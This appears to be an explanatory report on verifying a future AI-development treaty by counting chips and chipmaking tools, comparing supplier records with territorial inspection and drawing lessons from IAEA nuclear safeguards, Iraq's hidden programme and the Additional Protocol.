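# Shifting AI treaty verification from supplier chokepoints to territorial inspection

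## What is the difference between verifying through suppliers and verifying by inspecting territory?

Arms-control treaties usually include verification procedures, which let each party check that the others are keeping to the agreed limits. No treaty yet limits the development of AI, but researchers have drafted some that rely on counting AI chips. New chips are made in factories called fabs, using machines that a handful of companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States have long sold to nearly everyone. An inspectorate could learn a good deal about a country's chip production from those companies' sales and service records. It could also send people into the country to look. The two methods give similar results while the foreign toolmakers have no competitors, but the results diverge once a country builds its own tools, which the foreign companies' records don't cover.

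### Why a treaty would count chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a halt to the race toward superintelligence. It proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and that monitors approve any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Nobody can observe arithmetic from outside a building. Chips are easier to observe, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

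Inspectors would do better to track each AI chip from the fab than to search for chips or data centres later. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the world has tens of thousands of data centres, of which probably only a small fraction hold AI chips, and that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. A secret data centre would be hard to find, and so would a stray chip, which looks like any other computer hardware from a distance.

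A count of existing chips stays accurate only if nobody is secretly making new ones. Scher and Thiergart think secret production would be difficult because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, and those facilities depend on machines that are few enough to track. They judge that tracking these machines would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years, as long as no alternative way of making chips becomes viable.

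Supplier verification is easier to start with chipmaking machines than with chips, because far fewer machines are sold. The industry shipped almost a trillion chips of all kinds in 2024, according to ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for chip-printing equipment. ASML sold 418 lithography systems that year, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), an investigation of the toolmakers by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The machines are also hard to do without. They account for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), McGuire's testimony to a House subcommittee. McGuire is a former White House and State Department official who argues for tighter export controls.

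### How chips are made, and on whose machines

A fab builds circuits one layer at a time on a blank silicon wafer, which for advanced chips is a disc 300 mm across. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take six months.

Each layer begins with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material over the wafer. The main suppliers of these machines are Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

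Lithography comes next. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive resist, often on a Tokyo Electron machine, and a lithography scanner then projects light through or off a patterned plate, the mask, to print the circuit. The finest feature a scanner can print follows from a formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

Here CD is the width of the smallest feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics gather and focus, and k1 is a factor for everything else in the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193-nanometre light. Immersion DUV scanners also keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light at an NA of 0.33, or 0.55 in the newest model. Dividing λ by NA gives about 143 for immersion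 DUV and 41 for standard EUV, so at equal k1 an EUV scanner prints features about three and a half times finer in one exposure.

ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners. Immersion scanners have come from ASML and from Nikon in Japan. A chipmaker without EUV can still print fine patterns with immersion scanners by exposing the same layer several times through different masks, though this adds steps and defects. Chinese firms made their 7-nanometre chips this way, on ASML machines. ("7 nanometres" is an industry label for a generation of chips, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.) A treaty that tracked only EUV scanners would therefore miss a working route to AI chips, so it would have to count immersion scanners too. Electron-beam writers, which draw a pattern directly onto the wafer, matter less. They are precise, but *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think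 tank CSIS, rules them out for volume production because they work point by point.

After printing, the fab etches the wafer with reactive gases, which eat away the exposed material and leave the pattern behind. Lam, Tokyo Electron and Applied also compete in etching equipment. The fab inspects the wafer throughout, because a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin a chip. KLA of the United States specialises in the measuring machines. The wafer then goes back for its next layer.

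An AI processor also needs a lot of memory. Memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make chips in their own fabs, using the same steps and largely the same tool suppliers as processor makers, then stack the chips into high-bandwidth memory. A memory shortage can hold back the rest of production. The House investigators cite an estimate that Huawei's output of its best AI chip would fall from 800,000 in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory stayed scarce. Packaging, the last step, joins processor and memory into one unit. Its toolmakers are more scattered and include Besi in the Netherlands and Disco in Japan. ASML shipped its first packaging scanner in 2025. That year, sales of assembly and packaging equipment rose 21 percent and sales of test equipment rose 55 percent. SEMI, the industry's trade association, links this growth to AI chips and their memory.

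Across the whole sequence, ASML, Applied, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron hold an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the market.

### Leverage and evidence

A supplier without competitors can cut off a buyer by refusing to sell. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, calls an input a chokepoint when advanced chipmaking needs it and only the United States and its allies provide it. The clearest example of using one is the Dutch government's 2019 decision not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV scanners to China. According to McGuire, China still could not make chips at 5 nanometres or below in November 2025.

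The leverage continues after the sale because the machines need parts, adjustment and repair. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's engineers. That may be right, but it hasn't been tested, and ASML was still servicing the machines when he testified. Khan made a similar point four years earlier and marked it as speculative.

The same commercial relationship produces evidence. Khan notes that toolmakers usually help install the machines they sell, which are room-sized and fragile. They then return for years to maintain and upgrade them. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past three decades are still in use, and upgrades and maintenance brought the company 8.2 billion euros in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Such a vendor knows which model it delivered to which fab, and often whether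 the machine is still running.

The House Select Committee on the CCP gave an idea of how much such files can reveal when it asked the five toolmakers for their customer data. It calculated that Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion with them in 2024 and that 69 percent of the money came from state-owned companies. It also found that five chipmakers under US restrictions were among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers. The committee didn't need Beijing's permission, but it did need the companies to cooperate and tell the truth, and it states in its report that it assumed their figures were accurate.

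Vendor records are weaker evidence of what happens to machines after delivery. Owners resell machines, and they can use a scanner bought for ordinary chips to make advanced ones. Khan found no precedent in China for diverting chipmaking equipment. The House committee suspects that Chinese firms may be diverting older immersion scanners, though it documents no case. It wants Washington to require toolmakers to inspect their customers' fabs and fit machines with location trackers, which suggests that existing records don't settle the question.

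Withholding supplier support to put pressure on a country can also cut off the evidence that suppliers' staff provide. When the US barred Americans from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, US toolmakers stopped all support there, both on site and remote. McGuire regards the Dutch and Japanese engineers who stayed as a loophole, but a treaty inspectorate would value their presence because they would be the last foreigners with a regular reason to be inside the fabs.

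A country that builds its own tools can escape both the suppliers' refusal to sell and their sales records. China began producing its own immersion scanners in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), and DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported the delivery of the first five. Suppliers lose leverage gradually, since a chipmaker with a few slow domestic scanners still wants foreign ones, but their sales records become incomplete as soon as the first domestic machine works.

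### Looking inside the country

Territorial inspection covers every relevant item in a country, whoever made it. The state submits a declaration listing its fabs and tools, and inspectors visit to check the list against what they find. Nuclear inspectors made a similar shift in the 1970s, from checking supplied items to checking whole countries. *Verification methods for international AI agreements (2024)* suggests that inspectors visiting a chip fab could also establish how many chips it makes and of what kind, and that they could stay on site permanently.

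Such visits need the host's continuing agreement. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart paper says that inspecting data centres in person takes "a tighter and more detailed agreement among participants" than remote methods would. A government that has signed can still delay a visit or expel the inspectors. The obligation would presumably be mutual, so Chinese or international inspectors would walk through fabs in Arizona, past processes that their owners guard closely.

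Inspectors can confirm that a country's declaration is correct, meaning that everything it lists is really there. It is much harder to show that the declaration is complete and that no building was left out.

| | Supplier records | Territorial inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Foreign toolmakers' sales, installation and service files | The state's declaration and inspectors' visits |
| Covers | Tools that cooperating companies sold | Tools of any make at sites open to inspectors |
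| Misses | Domestic tools, many resales, changes of use | Sites that the state conceals |
| Consent needed from | The toolmakers and their home governments | The inspected state, for as long as visits continue |

### A country with 100 foreign scanners and some of its own

Suppose a country has 100 immersion scanners from abroad and 10 that it built itself. The foreign vendors show a treaty inspectorate their records, which list 100 scanners, each with a serial number, a model, a delivery address and perhaps a last service date.

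If the vendors' records list 100 scanners sold to a country and nobody else could have supplied one, the country has at most 100. An inspectorate that found all 100 in declared fabs could stop looking. If the country also makes its own scanners, the total is 100 plus an unknown number, D. The records still show how many foreign machines entered the country, but they no longer set an upper limit on the total.

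Here D is 10, so the books cover 100 of 110 machines, or 91 percent. If the country keeps building until D is 100, they cover half. The inspectorate cannot calculate either percentage from the books, because it would need to know D, and the books contain the same 100 entries in both cases.

How much this matters depends partly on how good the domestic machines are. Khan reported in 2021 that the immersion scanner Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was developing would probably process wafers at less than a third of the speed of the leading models. At a third of the speed, 10 domestic scanners would add the capacity of about three foreign ones, or about 3 percent of the country's total, and 100 would add the capacity of about 33, or a quarter of the total.

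Even in the small case, the 3 percent figure understates the risk, because a government that meant to cheat would run its permitted production on the foreign scanners, which are being watched, and keep the domestic ones for the rest. A 300 mm wafer has room for about sixty processors the size of an H100, so a hundred good wafers would carry about 6,000, and frontier training uses thousands of chips. Ten domestic scanners would therefore be significant, even though real yields would be lower and a secret line would also need deposition, etching, inspection, memory and packaging, all of which give intelligence services more to find.

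In both cases, the vendors' records are still useful for checking what the country declares. If its list omits a serial number that ASML has on file, the government has to explain where that machine went. But the vendors' records don't cover domestically made machines. A country with 100 foreign scanners and 100 domestic ones could declare all the foreign scanners and only 60 of the domestic ones, and every serial number in the vendors' records would still match. Someone would have to search inside the country to find the other 40.

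## What do AI treaty proposals already ask of chipmakers and toolmakers?

Inspectors looking for those 40 scanners could start from existing methods. An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how a government might obtain AI chips without declaring them and how inspectors could detect this, mostly with techniques from nuclear arms control. Later proposals have added timetables and treaty language. Nearly all of them depend on the world's chipmakers having only a few suppliers, and they include little about countries that make their own tools.

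### Baker's routes to secret chips

Baker imagines a treaty under which each state reports its cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them, giving each chip's location and unique identifier. He offers the scheme as evidence that reliable checks could exist, but does not recommend it.

A government could truthfully declare a fab and all its machines but under-report how many chips they make. Baker suggests fitting instruments to the machines, or to their power supply, to record production. Inspectors would also look for undeclared purchases of materials and continuously monitor the fab's exits for undeclared shipments of chips.

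Inspectors would need a different search to find extra machines hidden inside a declared fab. They would walk the floor looking for tools that aren't on the list, compare the building with its declared layout to check for secret rooms, and monitor the gates for machines and components going in as well as chips coming out.

A government could also build a fab and never declare it. Inspectors can't use instruments or search the floor in a fab they haven't found, so Baker relies on two other sources of evidence. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of construction, and the inspectorate would monitor what fab suppliers sell. If either found something suspicious, inspectors could make a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a particular site that a treaty member suspects.

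Of these checks on undeclared fabs, only supplier monitoring could cover a whole country systematically. Satellites and spies may miss a building, and inspectors must know the location of a suspected fab before they can carry out a challenge inspection. But a fab can't run without tools, so if inspectors can see every toolmaker's sales, they should be able to detect a secret fab by finding machines that were shipped but never declared.

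Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring sales has an 80 percent chance of exposing an undeclared fab and that intelligence agencies have an independent 50 percent chance of spotting it. The chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, so the detection rate is 90 percent, which just meets Baker's definition of a highly reliable check. If the fab buys its tools from a domestic company whose sales nobody monitors, and its materials are domestic too, only the intelligence agencies are left to detect it and the chance of missing it rises to 50 percent. It would rise less if the fab still bought materials from monitored suppliers, because Baker would have inspectors watch those sales as well.

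Parts of Baker's scheme would apply to a state that makes its own tools, though he doesn't discuss that case. The duty to declare machines applies whoever made them. He also tentatively suggests cameras and gate monitoring at factories further up the supply chain, with a focus on highly centralised suppliers. Inspectors could use both at a Chinese toolmaker if Beijing allowed it.

If secret production succeeds, his scheme still has other safeguards. He counts at least five layers of defence against the secret possession and use of many AI chips, including some meant to find chips already in a hidden data centre. These later layers may be weak. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide a site of that size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate 10,000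 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000. A hundred good wafers would yield about 6,000 processors, which falls between the 5,000 that a state could probably hide and the 10,000 that intelligence services could probably locate.

The burden of inspections on chipmakers depends on whether inspectors can measure output while the fab keeps running. Baker thinks the number of visits would be manageable, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, and he found that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern chip facilities. But his low estimate of the cost of interruptions assumes that fabs can keep running during inspections, and he warns that the cost could otherwise be much higher.

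### How soon inspectors could start

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as "High", and estimate that these measures would take less than a year to design and implement. Inspectors would use cameras, stock audits and employee interviews to check that a fab has the capacity its owner claims and isn't making or shipping chips without authorisation.

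The rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, so the one-year figure measures technical readiness. Persuading the United States and China to open their fabs to each other could take far longer. Scher and Thiergart describe their estimates as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

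Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about tracking the supply chain itself. They rate tracking its major parts, from raw materials to EUV machines and clean-room components, as "Medium", with a timeline of one to three years. That rating means some new technology is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably develop it in a year. They also doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

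They worry less about a secret chip industry. "Covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult," they write, and suggest that international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. They would also track the hundreds to thousands of people with the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, because a country would struggle to build state-of-the-art chip production without them.

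This argument is persuasive about a government starting from nothing, which would have to recruit the engineers, develop the machines and hide both, but less so about one that already has a legal tool industry. Such an industry can hire engineers and order parts openly. To equip a secret fab, the government would only have to understate how many machines left the factory. Tracking engineers would also help less, since they would have a lawful reason to build scanners and might not know where each machine was going.

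Scher and Thiergart particularly worry that highly capable AI systems could help develop an alternative way of making chips. Domestically made immersion scanners are a more ordinary alternative. If these scanners leave inspectors unsure whether they know about every fab, the inspectors will have to go back to searching for hidden data centres.

### Article VI of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft turns similar ideas into treaty language. Under Article VI, a Coalition Technical Body, which serves as the inspectorate, would coordinate production monitoring. Monitors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. They would cover processor and high-bandwidth memory fabs, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. If they couldn't monitor a fab adequately, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could. An Executive Council, initially consisting of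 the United States and China, could also cap annual AI chip production so that no country built up enough spare capacity to break out of the agreement quickly.

Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which would need a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. They propose something similar for Taiwan's fabs.

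Article VI also calls for monitoring of "key inputs to chip production", to ensure that "unmonitored supply chains are not established". As written, this covers tools that a country makes for itself. The draft's definition of chipmaking equipment includes lithography, deposition, etching, measuring, testing and packaging machines, whoever built them, and its rules on transfers apply to domestic sales as well as exports. Another article restricts research into better ways of fabricating AI chips. The inspectorate would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Much of the development work at Chinese toolmakers and at ASML would presumably be either prohibited or monitored.

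The article's wording is broader than Scher and colleagues' case for its feasibility, which rests mostly on today's suppliers. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants support the generation that most AI chips use. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines. Scher and colleagues conclude that this supply chain would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret.

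They add that they don't want to overstate the point, because China has "an emerging domestic supply chain" that already produces some notable AI chips. Even so, they think monitoring existing production "seems quite feasible". That may well be right for Chinese fabs whose locations are public. The caveat about China's domestic supply chain matters more for fabs that don't exist yet, and their commentary on the article doesn't explain how monitors would count the tools that could equip those fabs.

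Their suggested starting point could also miss some of those tools. They would begin with memory, processors, the later production steps and key inputs such as EUV machines, but they don't name immersion scanners.

The draft is much more specific about chips than about chipmaking tools. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to submit a register of its large chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Article VI sets no such deadline for a register of chipmaking tools and leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

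If American intelligence suspected an undeclared fab in China, the draft would let the Executive Council call a challenge inspection, and China would have to open the site within 24 hours of the call. But the council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the United States and China use their own intelligence agencies to verify compliance, which the other side promises not to obstruct. They also warn that bottlenecks in the supply chain may loosen the longer governments delay.

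### Proposals that start from the data centre

Other researchers have focused on how known chips are used. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, mainly examines whether states could verify rules about the computations inside data centres. It discusses inspecting fabs to check that chips match the agreed designs and have no built-in way around the controls. It also favours custody records at each step of the supply chain.

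Harack and colleagues cite the dominance of ASML and TSMC as one reason for optimism about verification, but they don't consider there what would happen if a country made its own lithography machines. This gap is notable because they meant their conclusions to hold up under technical and political change. They assume, for instance, that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres and that algorithms may improve rapidly, but none of their four pessimistic assumptions concerns chip supply becoming less concentrated.

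Their discussion of intelligence concerns data centres, but it is also relevant to undeclared fabs. They doubt that states can count on spies and satellites, since security practices change and a government that discovers a violation may keep quiet to protect its source. An inspectorate without complete sales records would depend heavily on tips from intelligence agencies. The nuclear record suggests that governments do sometimes share what they know. Baker identified four states where the IAEA had investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely with such tips. These cases can't show how many sites the agencies missed.

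Baker returned to the problem with a group that included several RAND researchers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make the absence of hidden data centres, and of large scattered collections of chips, an explicit goal of verification. They propose six layers of checks:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network connections between chips
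- sensors that measure properties such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. This is hard to accept for chips from a secret production line, because the manufacturer could leave out the security features and inspectors can't attach taps or sensors to chips they don't know about. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence would have to expose the line, and could do so whether its tools were Dutch or Chinese. But Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The paper's summary of the scheme doesn't mention fabs or toolmakers.

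*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, describes a way for rival states to check how known chips are used. It explicitly sets aside the objection that a government and its companies could together build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. The draft describes this problem as "very important" but outside its scope, with solutions that are more political than technical.

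### Which checks still work on home-made tools

Most of the proposed checks don't depend on who made the machines. The exceptions are the checks that would reveal an undeclared fab.

| Check | Tools from monitored foreign suppliers | Home-made tools |
|---|---|---|
| Production instruments in declared fabs | Can reveal under-reported output | Still work, but the domestic toolmaker may have to help fit them |
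| Floor searches of declared fabs | Can find extra machines, with vendors' lists as a guide | Can find extra machines, with no outside list for comparison |
| Monitoring toolmakers' sales | Can expose machines that went to an undeclared fab | Fails unless the host country opens its toolmakers to inspectors |
| Monitoring sales of parts and materials | Can expose unexplained purchases | Works only for items that still come from monitored suppliers |
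| Intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews | Can provide leads | Can provide leads, though fewer foreign engineers are there to notice anything |
| Challenge inspections | Can follow up a tip or a gap in sales records | Can follow up a tip |

The country that declared only 60 of its 100 domestic scanners could hide the other 40 in a declared fab or in a separate building. Inspectors with the right to walk the fab floor would have a good chance of finding them there. The vendors' records would not lead inspectors to a separate building, so they would need a tip, a satellite image or a suspicious purchase.

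Production instruments raise a smaller difficulty. ASML could help inspectors fit a reliable meter to an ASML scanner. A domestic toolmaker could do the same for its own machines, but it answers to the government under inspection, so inspectors might not trust its meters. Baker's alternative, metering the power supply, would avoid some of this problem because inspectors could bring their own equipment.

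Foreign suppliers' records are most likely to remain useful for tracking purchases of parts and materials. If a domestically built scanner used an imported lens or laser, the foreign supplier would still have a record of the sale, as it would if a secret fab imported its photoresist. Records of parts would be harder to interpret than the sale of a complete scanner, because a toolmaker could order the same part as a spare or for a machine it had declared.

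## How did nuclear safeguards move from supplied items to whole countries?

Nuclear inspection also began with suppliers. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces it to the countries that first exported reactors and uranium. These countries made their customers promise to use the goods only for peaceful purposes, and some sent their own inspectors to check. After its founding in 1957, the IAEA took over these inspections, and for about a decade it mostly inspected exported goods. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) then extended inspection to all the nuclear material in most countries. But inspectors missed a large secret programme in Iraq until 1991, and the IAEA had to ask governments for wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

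### Following the supplied item

The IAEA set out the rules for its early inspections, which diplomats call safeguards, in a 1965 document called INFCIRC/66. It extended the rules in 1966 and 1968 to plants that make reactor fuel or extract plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors could enter a country only under an agreement with its government. These agreements usually covered particular reactors, equipment or fuel that a foreign supplier had provided.

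The IAEA kept an inventory of what it could inspect under each agreement. *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), an IAEA study comparing types of agreement, explains how the inventory grew. Supplied reactors and fuel went on the main list, along with any plutonium made with them and any further plutonium made with that plutonium. A plant that the country had built itself went on a subsidiary list, but only while it held listed material. If such a plant processed supplied uranium, inspectors could inspect the plant until the uranium left.

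Everything else could lawfully stay uninspected. The 1989 study lists safeguards in Israel on a 5-megawatt research reactor and on some heavy water from the United States, but none on a 26-megawatt reactor in the Negev desert. France had helped build the Negev reactor without requiring IAEA inspection, and most outside experts believe it made the plutonium for Israel's nuclear weapons. The IAEA could truthfully report that nobody had misused the research reactor without knowing anything about the one in the Negev.

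In 1974, India tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and called the explosion peaceful. Agreements under INFCIRC/66 banned the use of listed items for "any military purpose", which left room for that argument. The IAEA responded by writing an explicit ban on nuclear explosives into later agreements.

A chip treaty on the INFCIRC/66 model would be fairly easy to start. In the country with 100 foreign scanners and 10 of its own, inspectors would list the 100 and any AI chips made with them. They might add a domestic scanner if it had an imported lens, or a domestic fab for as long as it used a foreign machine. But the agreement wouldn't cover a fab that used only domestic tools, so its owner could make AI chips there without breaking any rule. Inspection would also spread less than it did in the nuclear case, because scanners don't make new scanners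 the way reactors make new nuclear material.

### Covering all of a country's nuclear material

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, allows five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. Its other members promise not to acquire any and must accept IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, wherever it came from. A committee of nearly 50 countries met 82 times in 1970 and 1971 to work out the details, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/153.

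Under an INFCIRC/153 agreement, the government starts by giving the IAEA a report on all its nuclear material. The IAEA turns this into a single inventory that makes no distinction between foreign and domestic material. The government then reports every change, and inspectors check the figures by counting, weighing and sampling. Each facility has one or more accounting zones, and for each zone the inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

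MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg, it should finish with 110 kg. If inspectors measure only 107 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg, which could reflect theft or measurement error. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, because a country might be able to make a bomb from that much. According to Carlson and colleagues, some reprocessing plants would handle so much plutonium that accounting couldn't reveal the loss of 8 kg over a year.

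The same sum should work better for scanners because they can be counted in whole numbers. A country that starts with 110 scanners, builds 20, exports 5 and scraps 2 should have 123. If inspectors count 121, two are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap. The weak point is the figure for new machines. A toolmaker that built 22 scanners but reported 20 could hide two, and the sum would still balance.

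INFCIRC/153 also doesn't require the IAEA to prove where missing material went. Its stated aim is to detect diversion to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so the agency can act against a government that has no reasonable explanation for a loss. A similar clause would be valuable in a chip treaty, because inspectors who found two scanners missing would have little chance of proving that the machines were printing AI chips.

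Inspectors' access within each plant narrowed when safeguards expanded to whole countries. David Fischer, a former assistant director general of the IAEA, described how this happened in the IAEA Bulletin (1997). INFCIRC/66 had not limited where inspectors could go inside a plant, and it let them visit larger reactors at any time. The leading industrial countries without nuclear weapons found this too permissive once they realised that inspectors would visit their own plants. They secured lower limits on the number of visits and tried to confine routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in each plant. Under an AI treaty, countries with advanced toolmakers would presumably bargain in the same way.

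### Making inspection a condition of sale

Countries that stayed out of the NPT could still buy nuclear equipment. According to a United Nations conference paper (2000), the older conditions of the Zangger Committee, a group of exporting countries, required inspection of the exported item and the nuclear material connected with it, but not of anything else in the buyer's country. A buyer could therefore accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build another one without inspection.

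In April 1992, the 27 countries of the Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Warsaw and largely closed this gap. They agreed not to send reactors, equipment, components, material or technology on their control list to a country without nuclear weapons unless that country had accepted inspection of all its peaceful nuclear material. The *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (IAEA, 1992) makes exceptions for existing contracts and for items essential to the safety of existing plants. At the same meeting, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) adopted export controls on about 65 more items with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.

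The suppliers were using their hold on the market to push buyers into an inspection system that had existed for 20 years. They had little influence over countries that could manage without them. India, Israel and Pakistan never accepted comprehensive safeguards, and IAEA conclusions for 2024 show that the agency was still inspecting only specified items in all three. The suppliers also made an exception when it suited them. Khan and Mahmood recount in *IAEA Additional Protocol* that a US-led campaign won India a waiver from the group in 2008, after which India signed civil nuclear agreements with major powers.

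### What inspectors missed in Iraq

INFCIRC/153 applied to all nuclear material in peaceful use, so countries had no right to leave any out, but in practice inspectors went to the sites that governments had declared. According to Carlson and colleagues, IAEA officials thought inspectors could not detect a completely separate secret programme with the methods of the time. The officials also considered it politically impossible for foreign inspectors to roam a country looking for hidden plants. They expected national intelligence agencies to find such plants and tell the IAEA.

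Fischer thought the accounting had become a distraction, which he called "mufomania". Experts spent much of the late 1970s and 1980s arguing about whether inspectors could safeguard a large reprocessing plant in Germany or Japan, while Iraq was developing its programme in secret.

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. It declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at the Tuwaitha research centre. Thorne (1992), one of the chief inspectors, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the IAEA visited these facilities twice a year. The facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site.

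Iraq was also spending more than $1 billion on at least five ways of enriching uranium (Albright, 1997, *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*). Its most developed method used large electromagnets to separate the type of uranium that bombs need. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War and later declassified much of the technology. When Iraqi scientists compared the options in 1981, they saw several advantages in this method, including that the main equipment wasn't on international export-control lists and that Iraq could design and make the prototypes itself. Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build its first production plant, at Tarmiya, but then began a replica at Ash Sharqat using only Iraqi builders.

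Iraq still needed some foreign help. German experts were crucial to its work on centrifuges, another enrichment method. Iraq also had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA, some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Inspectors might have had questions if they had been able to compare those countries' export records with Iraq's declarations. But Iraq had also extracted uranium from its own ores while making phosphate fertiliser, which foreign export records would not have shown.

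Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them access to the whole country. Iraq had described Tarmiya as a transformer factory, but the first team noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for that. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up disc-shaped objects, which turned out to be the magnets. The second team tracked the equipment to a military camp, where two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles. Although the inspectors had the right to go anywhere, they depended on intelligence to know what to look for.

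Iraq had also cheated inside inspected facilities. A 1991 IAEA board record mentions undeclared plutonium production and separation there, though Thorne puts the amount at only six grams. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its leaders also ordered a crash programme to turn their inspected reactor fuel into a bomb. The IAEA had accounted for that fuel correctly, but this hadn't stopped Iraq from planning to seize it.

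It is hard to judge how long the secret would have lasted without the war. Albright estimates that Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule and would not have produced its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium before 1992. Such a large plant might have been detected once it was running. But the IAEA Bulletin's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997) notes that no country with strong suspicions about Iraq had reported them to the agency. Harack and colleagues therefore had good reason to doubt that a treaty can rely on intelligence agencies to share what they find.

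### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA already had the right to make special inspections at undeclared locations, and its board reaffirmed this after the discoveries in Iraq. North Korea nevertheless refused one in 1993. Hans Blix, then the director general, pointed out that his inspectors could not search whole countries, so the right was of little use unless they knew where to look. The agency therefore concentrated on getting more information. Existing agreements let it take environmental samples at declared sites and arrive there without notice. It wanted new legal authority for anything more intrusive, and in 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, for countries to add to their agreements.

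A country that adopts the protocol has to report to the IAEA on its nuclear plans, related manufacturing and trade in specified equipment, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site and visit the manufacturing locations the country has reported. They can also ask for access to other places the IAEA has identified, and take samples there.

The rules on manufacturing are the closest nuclear precedent for inspecting companies that make chipmaking tools. The *List of Activities Referred to in Article 2.a.(iv) of the Protocol* (1998) includes making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling centrifuges and making electromagnetic separators like the ones Iraq had. A country has to declare this work even though a newly built centrifuge contains no uranium. A similar list for chipmaking would require China to declare where Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment builds scanners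 and on what scale, and the Netherlands to do the same for ASML.

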